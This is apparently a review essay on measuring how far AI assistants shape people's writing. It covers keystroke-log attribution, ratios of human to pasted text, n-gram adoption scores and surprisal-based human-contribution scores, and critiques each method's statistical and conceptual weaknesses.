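The suggestions didn't reliably make the work easier. Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that covers factors such as mental demand, effort and feeling rushed. The average total was 3.61 without help and 3.38 with it on the analytical task, and 3.65 without help and 3.95 with it on the creative task. Neither difference was significant. One of the 14 workload comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, with people who had the outline reporting more effort than people without it (5.74 compared with 4.92). Chance alone would produce about one such result in that many comparisons.

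People with AI help didn't finish faster either. They took about three minutes longer on the analytical task (18.2 minutes compared with 15.2) and nearly five minutes longer on the creative one (20.9 compared with 16.3). Completion times varied so much that neither difference is statistically significant. For the analytical task, the data are consistent with anything from finishing about three minutes faster with help to finishing about nine minutes slower.

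By contrast, the earlier paper *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) found that people answered three emails in 8.53 minutes on average when the AI drafted whole messages, compared with 16.40 minutes without AI. Suggestions for single sentences saved no significant time, perhaps because people spent time choosing between them. Welzel and Vincent explain their own result similarly, suggesting that people may put less effort into producing text and more into judging the AI's. They didn't test this, but it seems plausible for a literary question, where a writer has to decide whether the AI's reading is any good.

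### Was it the task or the form of help?

Welzel and Vincent call the form of help the "clearest similarity lever" in their study, and suggest that designers who want to reduce excessive adoption might change the form of help instead of adding warnings. The experiment can't support this on its own, because everyone who received a finished paragraph was analysing Bob's decision and everyone who received an outline was writing fiction. People may borrow less when they write fiction. Welzel and Vincent acknowledge this problem in their limitations. To separate the two explanations, they would also need some people to analyse Bob's decision with an outline and others to retell the scene with a finished scene from the AI.

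Even the claim that the two tasks had different effects is shaky. A significant result in one task and a non-significant one in the other doesn't establish a difference between them; that requires testing the gap between the two effects directly. On Jaccard, the suggestion added 0.024 in the analytical task and 0.006 in the creative one, and a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.16 or higher for that gap. On the meaning score, the standardised effect was actually slightly larger with the outline (0.45) than with the paragraph (0.34), though neither was significant. With groups this small, the experiment would detect a true effect of half a standard deviation only about 40% of the time, so its null results for the creative task are weak evidence of no influence.

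The creative task also compares prose with an outline made of headings and short phrases. A retelling of Jimmy's scene is unlikely to contain a phrase like "Choosing duty with compassion", even if the writer has Jimmy do exactly that. The researchers say to interpret each score relative to the baseline for the same task. This accounts for the creative scores starting lower, but it doesn't make them a better measure of what people took from an outline.

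### A paired test that crosses tasks

For the results across both tasks, the researchers used a paired test, which compares each person's score with AI help to their score without it. This normally removes differences between individuals, but here each person's two texts answered different prompts and were scored against different suggestions.

People who had help with the analytical task had an average Jaccard score of 0.082 on their unaided creative text and 0.128 on their aided analytical text, a rise of 0.046. People who had help with the creative task averaged 0.104 without help and 0.087 with it, a fall of 0.017. The published overall effect of 0.015 is the average of that rise and that fall. The second group scored lower with help because the creative task produces lower scores for everyone, not because the outline made their writing less like the AI's.

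Since the two groups are nearly equal in size, the difference between the tasks almost cancels out of the average. But it adds a lot of irrelevant variation to the individual comparisons, which makes the test less sensitive. Adjusting for the task would probably have lowered the overall p-value for Jaccard from 0.050 to about 0.02, so the published analysis is too cautious in this respect. The separate results for each task avoid the problem because they compare people who answered the same prompt.

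Order effects are harder to deal with. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, reviewed 67 experiments in which each person tried every condition in varying order. They warn that people learn or get tired, that some orders may be more favourable than others, and that the effects of the first condition may carry over into the second. They endorse earlier guidelines that replace simple tests with a statistical model containing separate terms for these effects. Only about 3% of the reviewed experiments modelled carryover. Drug trials can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but participants can't unlearn a technique between sessions.

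Reading an AI suggestion about Bob and Jimmy in the first task could affect what someone writes without AI in the second, a problem known as carryover. For example, a person might read the AI's paragraph, which ends with Jimmy putting justice before loyalty, and then rewrite Jimmy's scene alone. The rewrite would still count as a no-AI text. The AI's outline could also influence a later analysis, since it presents the story as a conflict between friendship and duty. If the researchers balanced the order evenly, about half of the baseline texts came from people who had already read one AI suggestion about the story. This would probably raise the baseline and make the measured influence too small. Comparing only each person's first text would remove the problem but leave about 12 people in each group.

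### Four scores, four chances

Testing four scores raises the chance of a false alarm. If the AI had no effect and the scores were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 19%. The scores overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125 here. Across both tasks, only sentiment match meets that threshold (p = 0.004), while wording has p = 0.050 and "structure" has p = 0.029.

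This result is uncomfortable because the paper describes sentiment match less completely than any other score. The analytical task provides stronger evidence. Both Jaccard (0.003) and sentiment match (0.002) pass there, and they would still pass if the correction covered all eight tests within the two tasks. The Jaccard result is the most convincing in the experiment, since anyone can recompute the score and it compares people who answered the same question. Its main weakness is that the answer lengths are missing. People with help spent slightly longer on average, and if they also wrote more, that alone could account for some of the extra shared words.

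Welzel and Vincent anticipate this objection by describing their tests as exploratory. They say they use p-values to describe the strength of a pattern, not as definitive evidence, and that the four scores are related and complementary. Two papers support their position. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2012) points out that most correction methods were designed for confirmatory studies, where researchers fix every choice before collecting data, and are poorly suited to exploratory work. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) goes further, arguing that a researcher who tests several separate hypotheses needs no correction for any of them, and needs one only for a joint claim that any one of the tests could support.

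By that standard, "the AI's suggestion raised sentiment match" needs no correction. "The AI's suggestion affected at least one of the four scores" does need one, and it still passes after correction because of sentiment match. But the paper also marks results below 0.05 with asterisks and states in bold that exposure to a suggestion "increased alignment" on multiple measures, which sounds much firmer than a hypothesis for others to test. The paper suggests that a future study could name one primary score before collecting data. Jaccard on the analytical task would be a sensible choice, and the study could also use several different AI paragraphs and record how much each person wrote.

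## Tracing each phrase to the writer or the AI from session records

A session record can often show which phrases in one person's essay came from the AI. Comparing group averages can't do this, though it can show that an AI's suggestion changed people's writing. The record is a time-stamped log of the writer's keystrokes and prompts, the AI's suggestions, and every insertion and deletion. A researcher can use it to find when a phrase such as "admirable loyalty" entered the text and check whether the writer typed it, pasted it or accepted it from the assistant. A similarity score leaves the researcher to guess whether the writer borrowed the phrase from the AI's paragraph.

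A phrase can come from the AI without the AI having changed the text. If a writer is about to type "for Jimmy" and accepts those two words from the assistant, they count as AI text in the log, even though the essay would have been the same without the AI.

### What a session record holds

*CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) is the best-known early collection of session records. It covers 1,445 sessions in which 63 crowd workers wrote stories and argumentative essays with GPT-3, an early large language model. Writers could ask for suggestions whenever they liked, then accept, edit or dismiss them.

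*Visual representation of co-authorship with GPT-3*, by Shibani, Rajalakshmi and colleagues, reproduces a few rows of one log. The writer types a letter, starts a new line and requests suggestions. One suggestion is "Priscilla smiled at him, and he walked over to her table." The writer selects it, the list of suggestions closes, and the log records the sentence's insertion with the source "api" (the AI) instead of "user".

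A program rebuilds the document by replaying these events in order, adding or removing characters at the logged positions. If it also labels each character with its source, it can identify the origin of every character left at the end. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) did this for the CoAuthor logs. Writers deleted only 7.2% of the characters the AI had inserted, compared with 9.6% of the characters they had typed themselves. They may have accepted AI text uncritically, or they may have picked text they were happy to keep. The second explanation is plausible because the suggestions were short, the writers had chosen them, and they typically paused for 2.8 seconds after accepting one.

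Newer collections cover other kinds of help. Jo and Raghavan's includes full chat transcripts and a snapshot of the writer's text every five seconds. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses 869 keystroke logs of experts editing scientific abstracts, some written by people and some by an AI. *Humanly* (2026) describes a writing platform that logs typing and any AI help given there. It can package a finished session as a sealed certificate for a teacher or reviewer to inspect.

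### Acceptance, modification and the AI's share of the text

The simplest measures come straight from the log:

AI share = AI-suggested characters in the final text / all characters in the final text

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted / suggestions shown

The acceptance rate for AI suggestions and the share of text written by people can give very different impressions of the same writing. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) reports that CoAuthor's writers accepted 72.3% of suggestions but wrote 72.6% of the text themselves. Both figures can be high because writers requested suggestions only about 12 times per text and did most of the writing in between.

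Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) found the reverse pattern in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. Writers in their comparison group accepted only 8.7% of suggestions, but 36.4% of the final text came from the AI. The system fetched a new suggestion every half second and displayed it in grey at the cursor, so many suggestions probably appeared while people were busy typing. Acceptance rates therefore depend heavily on how often the interface offers a suggestion, and it makes little sense to compare the 8.7% with CoAuthor's 72.3%.

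The modification rate is meant to measure how often people change the suggestions they accept. Gao and colleagues define it as the number of accepted suggestions that the writer modified, divided by the total number of suggestions. They can't have calculated it that way, because the comparison group's average was 0.114, higher than its acceptance rate of 0.087, and nobody can modify a suggestion without first accepting it. They probably divided by the number of accepted suggestions. They also counted a suggestion as modified if it didn't appear in the final essay, so one the writer deleted entirely would count the same as one with a corrected comma.

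Edited suggestions also make the AI's share harder to measure. Gao and colleagues handle them by finding the longest common subsequence of the suggestion and the final text. Suppose a writer accepts "Bob was loyal but misguided" and changes the last word to "foolish". The final phrase has 25 characters including spaces, and 18 of them come from the AI. But "misguided" and "foolish" both contain "is", so a program that matches individual characters would credit the AI with 20 characters and put its share at 80% instead of 72%.

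### Two ratios for student essays

Chat assistants need a different approach, because the AI's text reaches the document only if the writer moves it there. Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *NIRVANA*, built an editor with ChatGPT alongside it and recorded 77 US college students writing an essay about machines replacing human workers. Students could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they wanted, and the median student sent two messages.

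The researchers counted four things: the words the student added (HA), the student's own words that the student later deleted (HD), the words pasted from ChatGPT (GP), and the pasted words that the student later deleted (GD). The Human Contribution Ratio is the share of the final essay that the student wrote:

HCR = (HA − HD) / [(HA − HD) + (GP − GD)]

Suppose a student writes 300 words, asks ChatGPT to polish them, and replaces the draft with ChatGPT's 300-word version. HA and HD are both 300, so the HCR is 0, the same as for a student who pasted in a finished essay and wrote nothing. Jelson and colleagues therefore added the Human Edit Ratio, which is the student's share of all the adding and deleting:

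HER = (HA + HD + GD) / (HA + HD + GP + GD)

The student who wrote a draft first now gets (300 + 300) / 900 = 0.67, while the one who only pasted still gets 0. This is an improvement, but any deletion raises the HER. A student who pastes a 300-word ChatGPT essay, deletes it and pastes another of the same length gets 300/900 = 0.33 without writing a word.

The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the students into four groups by these two ratios:

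| Profile | Students | Average HCR | Average HER | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead Authors | 37 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Pasted little or nothing into the final essay |
| Collaborators | 15 | 0.53 | 0.62 | Mixed their own text with ChatGPT's |
| Drafters | 11 | 0.09 | 0.64 | Wrote a draft, then replaced it with ChatGPT's version |
| Vibe Writers | 14 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Pasted in an essay and barely changed it |

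Vibe Writers finished fastest. Lead Authors wrote more readable essays than the other three groups and felt more ownership of them than Collaborators or Vibe Writers did. Students who sent ChatGPT more messages tended to write longer essays and spend more time on them, though the study can't show that the messages caused either.

The ratios count only words, so they are weak support for Jelson and colleagues' suggestion that the size of the Lead Author group may ease concerns about widespread dependence on AI. When the researchers replayed individual sessions, they found a Lead Author who had pasted the assignment into ChatGPT, taken ideas from the response, and then written the essay alone. They also found a Collaborator who had taken most of the essay's text and ideas from ChatGPT, including the position it defended, and made small edits to fit a personal style. The researchers considered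 ChatGPT the primary author of that essay. The essays were also ungraded, and students may behave differently when writing for a grade.

### Matching sentences in a climate report

A word count would also miss sentences that the writer reworded but that still make the AI's point. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) matched sentences by theme instead. Thirteen climate scientists, all co-authors of the paper, used an assistant based on Google's Gemini models to write a report on whether a major system of Atlantic currents is stable. The assistant wrote the first draft, and the scientists revised it over several weeks. Gemini then matched sentences in the draft to those in the final report that expressed the same theme, and one of the co-authors checked every match.

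The study uses two measures:

retention = draft sentences with a match in the final text / all draft sentences

intervention = 1 − (final sentences with a match in the draft / all final sentences)

The scientists kept nearly all of the draft's themes. Of its 131 sentences, 123 had a match in the final report, so retention was 93.9%. But most of the final report was new, with 168 of its 288 sentences having no match in the draft, so intervention was 58.3%.

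However, a sentence can count as "retained" even if its advice changes considerably. For example, one retained draft sentence recommended refining the theory of early warning signals to reduce false alarms. The final version recommended that researchers move beyond purely statistical signals and monitor physical indicators such as freshwater transport.

A more serious problem with the intervention score is that it can count the AI's writing as human work. Buck and colleagues take the score to mean that the scientists contributed 58.3% of the final content. But it only compares the first draft with the final report, and the scientists kept using the assistant in between. The assistant generated about 80% of all revisions. A sentence it wrote in the third week would have no match in the first draft, so it would count as the scientists' work. The researchers also asked Gemini to estimate who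 had contributed what to the revisions, and it attributed about 25% of the content to the AI, but they acknowledge that this self-evaluation is hard to validate. So 58.3% is the share of the report that was new since the first draft, and the scientists wrote an unknown portion of it.

### Jo and Raghavan's adoption score

Jo and Raghavan needed a score that would work however people used a chat assistant, whether they asked for a full draft, a rewritten paragraph or a single phrase. They calculated it for the AI-assisted writers in their experiments on short stories and product pitches. Their method compares the final text with everything the AI produced during the session:

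1. Split the final text into overlapping n-grams.
2. Look for each n-gram in the AI's outputs. If it doesn't appear in any of them, it doesn't count as AI text.
3. If it does appear, find the earliest output that contains it and check the prompt that produced that output. If the n-gram is already in the prompt, the writer supplied it, so it doesn't count.
4. Divide the number of n-grams that remain by the total number in the final text.

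As a formula,

A = AI-attributable n-grams / all n-grams in the final text

The prompt check can change the score substantially. Suppose a writer asks the AI, "Finish this sentence: Bob kept his promise after twenty years". The AI returns "Bob kept his promise after twenty years, but loyalty blinded him", and the writer uses that sentence as the whole answer. Ignoring punctuation and treating each word as a token, the answer has 11 words and nine 3-grams. All nine appear in the AI's output, so without the check the score would be 9/9 = 1. But five of them, from "Bob kept his" to "after twenty years", were already in the prompt. The check excludes those five, leaving the four that include part of the new ending, so the score falls to 4/9 ≈ 0.44.

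The check covers only the prompt that led directly to the output. Suppose a writer pastes in a draft and asks for general comments, then writes "Now rewrite it". If the rewrite is the first output to repeat the writer's phrases, the program will search for them only in "Now rewrite it", not find them, and attribute them to the AI. Checking all the writer's earlier messages and the earlier snapshots of the document would fix this.

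The choice of n matters because changing one word breaks every n-gram that contains it. Jo and Raghavan used n = 10 for the stories, which were 250 to 350 words long, and n = 3 for the pitches, which were 100 to 125 words. A 300-word story has 291 10-grams, so changing one word in the middle breaks about 3% of them. The same change in a 100-word pitch would break 11% of its 10-grams but only 3% of its 3-grams. Shorter runs are more likely to match by chance, which is a reason not to use 3-grams for everything. But if a writer replaced every tenth word of a pasted AI story of any length, the 10-gram score would drop to 0 even though 90% of the words were still the AI's.

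Jo and Raghavan also tested other values of n and a version based on embeddings. In that version, a sentence counts as AI text if its cosine similarity to a sentence in one of the AI's outputs is at least 0.85 and it doesn't closely match the prompt. The correlations between versions were at least 0.94 for the stories and 0.89 for the pitches, so the choice of version probably made little difference to their overall conclusions. Correlations this high are easier to get when most people either borrow heavily or hardly borrow at all, as they did here. The versions could still give different results for an individual who paraphrased a lot.

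### What the records miss

Some of these gaps depend on how the researcher uses the log. If a student reads ChatGPT's answer and retypes it word for word, the Human Contribution Ratio counts it all as the student's own work, because the student pasted nothing. Jo and Raghavan's score would detect the copying, since it compares the texts. Neither measure would detect a loose paraphrase, though the embedding version might detect a close one.

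Ideas are harder to trace than phrases. One student in the NIRVANA study asked ChatGPT for a full essay, used it only as reference material, and wrote something different. The log contains both texts, so a researcher can look for shared arguments. But those arguments might have come from the assignment, which gave every student three perspectives to discuss. Jelson and colleagues describe tracing ideas in this way as an open challenge.

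Text from outside the editor causes a different problem, because the log contains no AI output to compare it with. NIRVANA's data include a count of words from external sources, but neither ratio uses it. Jo and Raghavan blocked pasting from outside, required participants to stay in full-screen mode, and ended the session after five violations. They still couldn't rule out that someone had used an AI on a second device.

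Timing can provide a clue when the AI's side of the conversation is missing. Davalos and Zhang simulated 400 sessions in which a writer pastes in at least 90% of the text and then edits it lightly. A simple rule that flagged any burst of more than 511 characters caught 97% of these and wrongly flagged 1.7% of real CoAuthor sessions. But they had designed the simulated behaviour themselves, and a large burst can also come from dictation, a teacher's template, or a draft written in another program. Someone who retyped the AI's text at a steady, natural pace could escape any check based only on timing. Davalos and Zhang therefore argue that a flag should lead to a conversation with the student and never be treated as proof of misconduct.

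### Why small edits can take a lot of effort

Edit distance, which measures how much a text was changed, tracks typing more closely than it tracks time, so it may be a poor measure of how much thought a writer put in. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, Devatine and Abraham (2024) analysed records of five professional translators correcting machine translations. For each translator, the correlation between edit distance and keystrokes was between 0.82 and 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation with editing time was between 0.55 and 0.73.

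*MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between edit distance and editing time in the CoAuthor logs, so edit distance accounts for only about a third of the variation in time.

Better distance measures help somewhat. Devatine and Abraham also had four accounting experts correct 200 AI-written answers each, with reference material they could copy from. They tried a measure based on file compression that treats a moved or copied passage as roughly one change instead of hundreds. Its correlation with editing time was 0.81 when the calculation included the reference material, compared with 0.59 for ordinary edit distance. Fang and colleagues gave more weight to factual corrections and changes of meaning than to surface edits, which raised their correlation from 0.59 to 0.69. Time is also an imperfect measure of effort, since a writer who pauses for a long time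 could be thinking carefully or taking a phone call.

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small change can take considerable judgement, while a large one may be mechanical. In the climate report, for example, the AI's draft expressed "Medium" confidence that human activity had weakened the Atlantic currents, and the scientists changed this to "Low". Buck and colleagues list this one-word edit as one of the two most consequential corrections to the draft.

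Unchanged sentences are even harder to interpret, because the log contains no edit whether the writer checked the AI's sentence carefully or barely read it. Do and colleagues had 30 beginners edit AI-written video descriptions for blind and low-vision audiences, and some subtle inaccuracies remained afterward.

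## Estimating the writer's share from how predictable the text is

When someone gives an assistant detailed instructions and lets it write all the prose, counting typed and pasted words puts that person's share at zero, even if the instructions contained every idea in the essay. In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (first posted in 2024, published in 2026), Xie, Qi and colleagues proposed a score that gives credit for the instructions. The score is the fraction of a text's unpredictability that disappears when a language model is given what the person typed.

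### Surprisal with and without the prompt

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so less likely tokens have higher surprisal. Surprisal is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of one half then has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. The surprisal of a whole text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

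Xie and colleagues calculate this sum twice for the final text, y. I(y) is the surprisal when the model sees no input, and I(y | x) is the surprisal when it sees the person's input, x. The human contribution is then

φ = 1 − I(y | x) / I(y)

If a text has 100 units of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 1 − 40/100 = 0.6. A prompt that made the text certain would score 1, and one that didn't help predict it would score 0. The score is negative if the prompt makes the text harder to predict.

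Suppose someone asks an AI to "write a paragraph about whether Bob was wise to wait". The request leaves the verdict, the evidence and the moral open, so the paragraph keeps much of its surprisal. If the person adds that Bob was loyal but foolish, that his long journey proves it, and that duty should come first, the paragraph becomes easier to predict and the score rises. Under Jo and Raghavan's phrase-matching method, the person would get little credit for these instructions if the AI reworded them.

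### How well the score matched people's judgements

Xie and colleagues tested the score on requests for polishing a complete draft, expanding a summary, writing from a title, and writing about a subject. The score fell in that order, as it should if it measures how much the person supplied. It agreed with 96% of people's judgements about which of two cases involved more human contribution. It still worked when prompts told the model to use rare words or imitate a human style.

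The 96% agreement comes only from pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and Xie and colleagues gave the judges their definition of human contribution beforehand. The figure therefore shows that people who apply this definition usually agree with the score when the difference is fairly large, but not that they would have chosen the definition themselves or that the score can separate close cases.

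In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) repeated the four-request test on 30 news items with Llama-3.1-8B. The average scores were 0.85 for polishing, 0.71 for a summary, 0.54 for a title and 0.49 for a subject. All four scores fell in the expected order for 23 of the 30 items. The average gap between a title and a subject was only 0.05, so a rule excluding gaps below 0.1 would probably have removed many of those comparisons.

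These averages also show why the score shouldn't be read as a literal percentage. Someone who supplied only a subject still scored 0.49, though few people would say that person contributed half of the article. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, attribute this to the formula's I(y) term, which is based on a model given no information about the task. Even a minimal request states the task, which makes the text much easier to predict. They argue that the baseline should be what a model could write from the task description alone. Welzel and Vincent's no-AI baseline follows the same kind of reasoning, since it subtracts the similarity that comes from everyone answering the same question.

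The score also depends on which model predicts the text. Amin and colleagues had several models write articles from the same 300 headlines, and each model scored its own articles. The average score was 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B, while their results imply about 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A person who typed the same headline into both would therefore seem to have contributed more with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

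One possible reason is that some models write more predictably than others. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated the average number of plausible next tokens a model has at each step. Alignment tuning, the later training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, cut this number by a factor of two to five, and sometimes from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. If a tuned model writes nearly the same article every time it sees a given headline, the headline makes the text highly predictable, and the formula counts that predictability as the person's contribution. Yang and colleagues didn't test Xie and colleagues' score, so this is only a plausible explanation for the difference between the two models.

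### Scoring a text without its prompt

A teacher or editor often has the finished text but not the prompt. For this case, Xie and colleagues estimate the minimum human contribution. They assume that, given any plausible prompt, the text's average surprisal per token would be no higher than a fixed value b. Putting that value into the original formula gives

minimum contribution = 1 − b / (average surprisal per token without a prompt)

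With b set at about 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B, an article that averages 0.85 units per token gets an estimated writer's share of 1 − 0.55/0.85, or about 0.35. This version agreed with 93% of people's judgements.

Since b is constant for a given model, the estimate depends only on how unpredictable the text is. Sharma and colleagues object that the estimate is just a restatement of perplexity, a standard measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, and that researchers have to set b by hand for each model. A low estimate does little harm if everyone remembers that it is a minimum, because a person may have written all of a very predictable essay. High estimates are the more serious problem, because Amin and colleagues calculate that any text averaging six units per token, which is typical of random characters, would get a minimum human contribution above 0.9.

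### A test with irrelevant strings

The four-request test has a weakness that a larger sample couldn't fix. Someone who provides a full draft gives the model more information than someone who provides a title, and also contributes more of the article's substance. Both the information and the contribution decrease from the request with a full draft to the request with only a subject, so the test can't show which of them affects the score.

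Amin and colleagues separated the two by adding information that contributed nothing to the substance. Seven models, with 3.8 billion to 753 billion parameters, each wrote articles from the 300 headlines in Xie and colleagues' news data. The researchers added a line of eight random strings, such as invented codes and measurements, to the end of each article. Each model then scored the same text three times, with a prompt that contained the same strings, different strings of the same kind, or no strings. Because the strings had nothing to do with the news, a valid measure of what someone contributed to the story should barely change between prompts.

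Letting the evaluating model see the matching strings raised the average score by 0.32 to 0.51 on a scale of 0 to 1, depending on the model, and raised the score in all 2,100 combinations of model and article. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.17 when the prompt contained no strings, about 0.43 when it contained different strings, and 0.68 when it contained the matching ones. Different strings helped because they revealed the format of the line, but the matching ones helped more in every case. In a repeat of the test with three models and 200 scientific abstracts, the matching strings raised the averages by 0.43 to 0.47, again without exception.

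The same problem arose when the models had worked the strings into the articles themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's articles averaged 0.85 when the evaluator had the full prompt and 0.15 when it had the prompt without the strings. The company running the assistant might have the full prompt on record, while a teacher might see only the part the student typed, so they could reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

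The strings were information in the prompt, and Amin and colleagues accept that the score measures information of this kind. They object to calling it human contribution, because then the most valuable thing a person can supply is anything hard to guess and easy to copy, whether or not it matters. They also accept that relevance depends on the task. For example, a sample number may be essential in a laboratory protocol but meaningless in a news story.

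The test shows that the score can change greatly for reasons unrelated to the writer's contribution, but it doesn't give a typical error for ordinary writing such as student essays. Ordinary essays don't contain random codes like the eight used in the test, and the effect was much smaller with ordinary words. When the researchers required two particular words in the article, the score rose by only about three points, and it made little difference whether the words were rare or common. However, essays do contain names, dates, quotations and technical terms, which can also be hard for the model to predict unless they are in the prompt.

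### Why a few strings count for so much

The explanation follows from the formula. Divide the text into parts, and let S be the surprisal of one part without the prompt and T its surprisal with the prompt, taking the preceding text into account both times. The parts add up to the whole, so the score for the whole text is

φ = (sum of S − T for all parts) / (sum of S for all parts)

Each part also has a score of its own, 1 − T/S. Multiplying that by S gives S − T, the amount of surprisal that the prompt removed from the part. The formula can therefore be rewritten as

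φ = sum of (the part's share of total surprisal × the part's own score)

The overall score is an average of the parts' scores, weighted by surprisal. The calculation doesn't use a part's length or its importance to the argument.

In Amin and colleagues' example, the body of an article has 400 units of surprisal and scores 0.40, and a line of strings has 100 units and scores 0.95 because the prompt contains them. The body has 400/500 of the total surprisal and the strings have 100/500, so the overall score is

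0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.32 + 0.19 = 0.51

The strings raise the score from 0.40 to 0.51 without changing the article. If the evaluator can't see them in the prompt, and nothing else in the prompt helps predict them, the score for the strings falls to 0 and the total for the same text falls to 0.32.

Random strings get a large weight because they are hard for a language model to predict. Each of their tokens has several units of surprisal, compared with about one for a token of fluent AI prose. Amin and colleagues estimate that the eight strings made up roughly half of the total surprisal in a Llama-3.1-8B article of about 200 words. That is why the average for this model could move by 51 points.

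The weighted average also predicts that the strings will help only when they score higher than the rest of the text. On the 30 news items, showing the evaluator the matching strings added 14 points to articles written from a title or a subject, 5 points to those written from a summary, and nothing to polished drafts, which already scored 0.85. These results support the explanation well, though they come from one model and a small sample.

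The same weighting can undervalue the most important word in an essay. "Bob was wise to wait" and "Bob was misguided to wait" defend opposite positions but differ by a single word, with perhaps a few units of surprisal. An unusual surname could easily have more, so a person who supplied the verdict might get less credit than one who supplied the surname.

In the version without a prompt, the strings raise the estimate just because they are rare. Adding them increased Llama-3.1-8B's average estimate of the minimum human contribution from 0.36 to 0.68, and the estimate rose for all 300 articles. Deleting every rare string before scoring would prevent this error, but it would also remove real measurements and names that the person supplied. Amin and colleagues recommend reporting which parts of the text produced the score, so readers can judge whether those parts matter.

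### When different histories leave the same record

Even a score that could detect irrelevant strings would still depend on the assumption that the person wrote the prompt. Suppose one student works out an argument, types a detailed draft, and asks an AI to polish it. Another student gets the same draft from a different AI and pastes it in with the same request. The prompts and final essays are identical, so any method that uses only those two texts must score both students the same.

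Call the true contributions c₁ and c₂, and the method's estimate a. The distances from a to c₁ and from a to c₂ must add up to at least the distance between c₁ and c₂:

|a − c₁| + |a − c₂| ≥ |c₁ − c₂|

At least one of the two errors must therefore be half of |c₁ − c₂| or more. If the first student contributed 0.8 and the second contributed 0, an estimate of 0.4 is wrong by 0.4 for both, and any other estimate is wrong by more than that for one of them. Amin and colleagues prove more generally that when many histories fit the same record, the largest possible error is at least half the range of contributions those histories allow. Adding randomness to the estimate doesn't lower this minimum.

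A better language model can't remove this limit, because the texts don't show who wrote them. It could learn that most students write their own drafts, but not whether a particular student did. The possible error also grows with the apparent contribution. A detailed prompt that seems to show a contribution of 0.8 could overstate the student's share by more than a bare title could, since an AI could have written either.

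This result is about the worst case, and average errors may be much smaller. If 95 of 100 students wrote their own drafts and had a share of 0.8, and the other five pasted in an AI's draft and had a share of 0, a method that estimated 0.8 for everyone would have an average error of only 0.04. That might be accurate enough for a study of how a class uses AI, but it wouldn't help a teacher find the five students who pasted in a draft.

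Methods that don't use surprisal have the same limit. Guo, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text*, use embeddings to calculate how much of the prompt's information appears in the output, and call the result "human involvement". This assumes that the information in the prompt came from the person. The definition is also odd because a prompt containing only a title could score highly if the article reflected all of it.

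*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) traces goals through a whole conversation. Its system uses language models to break the task into specific requirements, such as including a rest stop in a travel plan, and identifies who introduced or influenced each one. In 638 real conversations, AI models accounted for 11 to 26% of the goal shaping, and they shaped the details more than the overall direction. Because this approach is based on what the messages mean, it should be better at ignoring irrelevant strings. But if a user pastes in a list of requirements from another chatbot, the user still appears to have introduced them.

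### Comparing the content with what a model would write

Sharma and colleagues avoid the question of who wrote the prompt by asking how much of a document's content a model would have produced from the task description alone. Their method works in steps:

1. A model writes a reference document from the task description.
2. A program extracts a list of facts from the reference and from the document under test.
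3. The model rebuilds each document from its facts, and the program measures the surprisal of the rebuilt versions, given only the task.
4. The program removes facts from both lists until a statistical test no longer finds the tested document more surprising than the reference.

The score is the fraction of facts removed by that point, so if the difference disappears when 30% of the facts remain, the score is 0.7. In a test based on 100 news stories, articles by people had a median score of 0.7, while articles the model wrote from the headline had a median of 0. Because the program never measures the original wording, translating an article into German or Korean and back barely changed its score. But articles by another model, and AI articles disguised with a paraphrasing tool, scored somewhat above the reference. Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to traces of style that survived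 the extraction.

This is a fairer starting point than a model given no information about the task, but the score measures only how original the text is relative to a model. A student who decides alone that Bob was loyal but foolish would probably score low, because the AI would have written the same thing. School essays scored lower than news articles, and Sharma and colleagues attribute this to students using fewer little-known facts. They warn against treating any score, high or low, as proof of authorship.

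Other researchers train classifiers to recognise where ideas came from. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) tried to tell whether each point in a scientific peer review came from a person, an AI or both. Their classifier scored about 90% on the original sentences, on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, but only about 60% after they rewrote the AI-generated sentences to remove cues of style. Much of its apparent success had come from recognising AI prose. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) also built a classifier for AI ideas, and collected documents that people had written from scratch using such ideas. Sharma and colleagues object that this classifier's training labels came from a detector of AI-written text, which responds to style.

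### What evidence of origin adds

Xie and colleagues' score is still an exact measure of how much a particular prompt helps a particular model predict a particular text. It could help compare how tightly different prompts, such as an outline and a one-line request, determine an assistant's output, if the same model scores both. Xie and colleagues caution that contributing information isn't the same as creativity or authorship. The distinction also matters in law. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the US Copyright Office's conclusion that, with the technology then available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make users authors of an AI's output.

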